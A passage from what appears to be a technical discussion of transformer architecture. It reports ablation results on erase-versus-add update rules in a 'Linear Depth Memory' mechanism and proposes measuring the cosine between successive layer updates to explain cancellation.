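Experiments on Linear Depth Memory compare erasing with plain addition more directly. In shorter training runs, González-Martínez and colleagues replaced the memory's usual update rule with two simpler ones. The first compares new content with what the memory already holds and writes the difference, much like the rule in *Deep Delta Learning*. The second only adds. Perplexity rose by 0.06 with the first and 0.07 with the second, so erasing made almost no difference. Turning off a separate setting that lets the memory's contents gradually fade lowered perplexity by 0.01. By contrast, interrupting the ordinary residual stream raised perplexity by 0.87 or 1.88, depending on the location, and both results were worse than having no memory.

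These results suggest that the alternatives help mainly by letting later layers read earlier information selectively. They don't show that models can work without deletion. An explicit erase step could add little even if deletion matters, because ordinary sublayers can already erase information by adding its negative to the stream, and models with Linear Depth Memory still have an ordinary stream where this can happen.

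Measuring the cosine between successive updates in trained models with several streams would help show why layers cancel earlier updates. If they do so because everything shares one stream, cancellation should be weaker when successive layers use different streams. If closed gates are the main cause, cancellation should remain wherever a gated sublayer reads the stream that the previous layer just wrote to.
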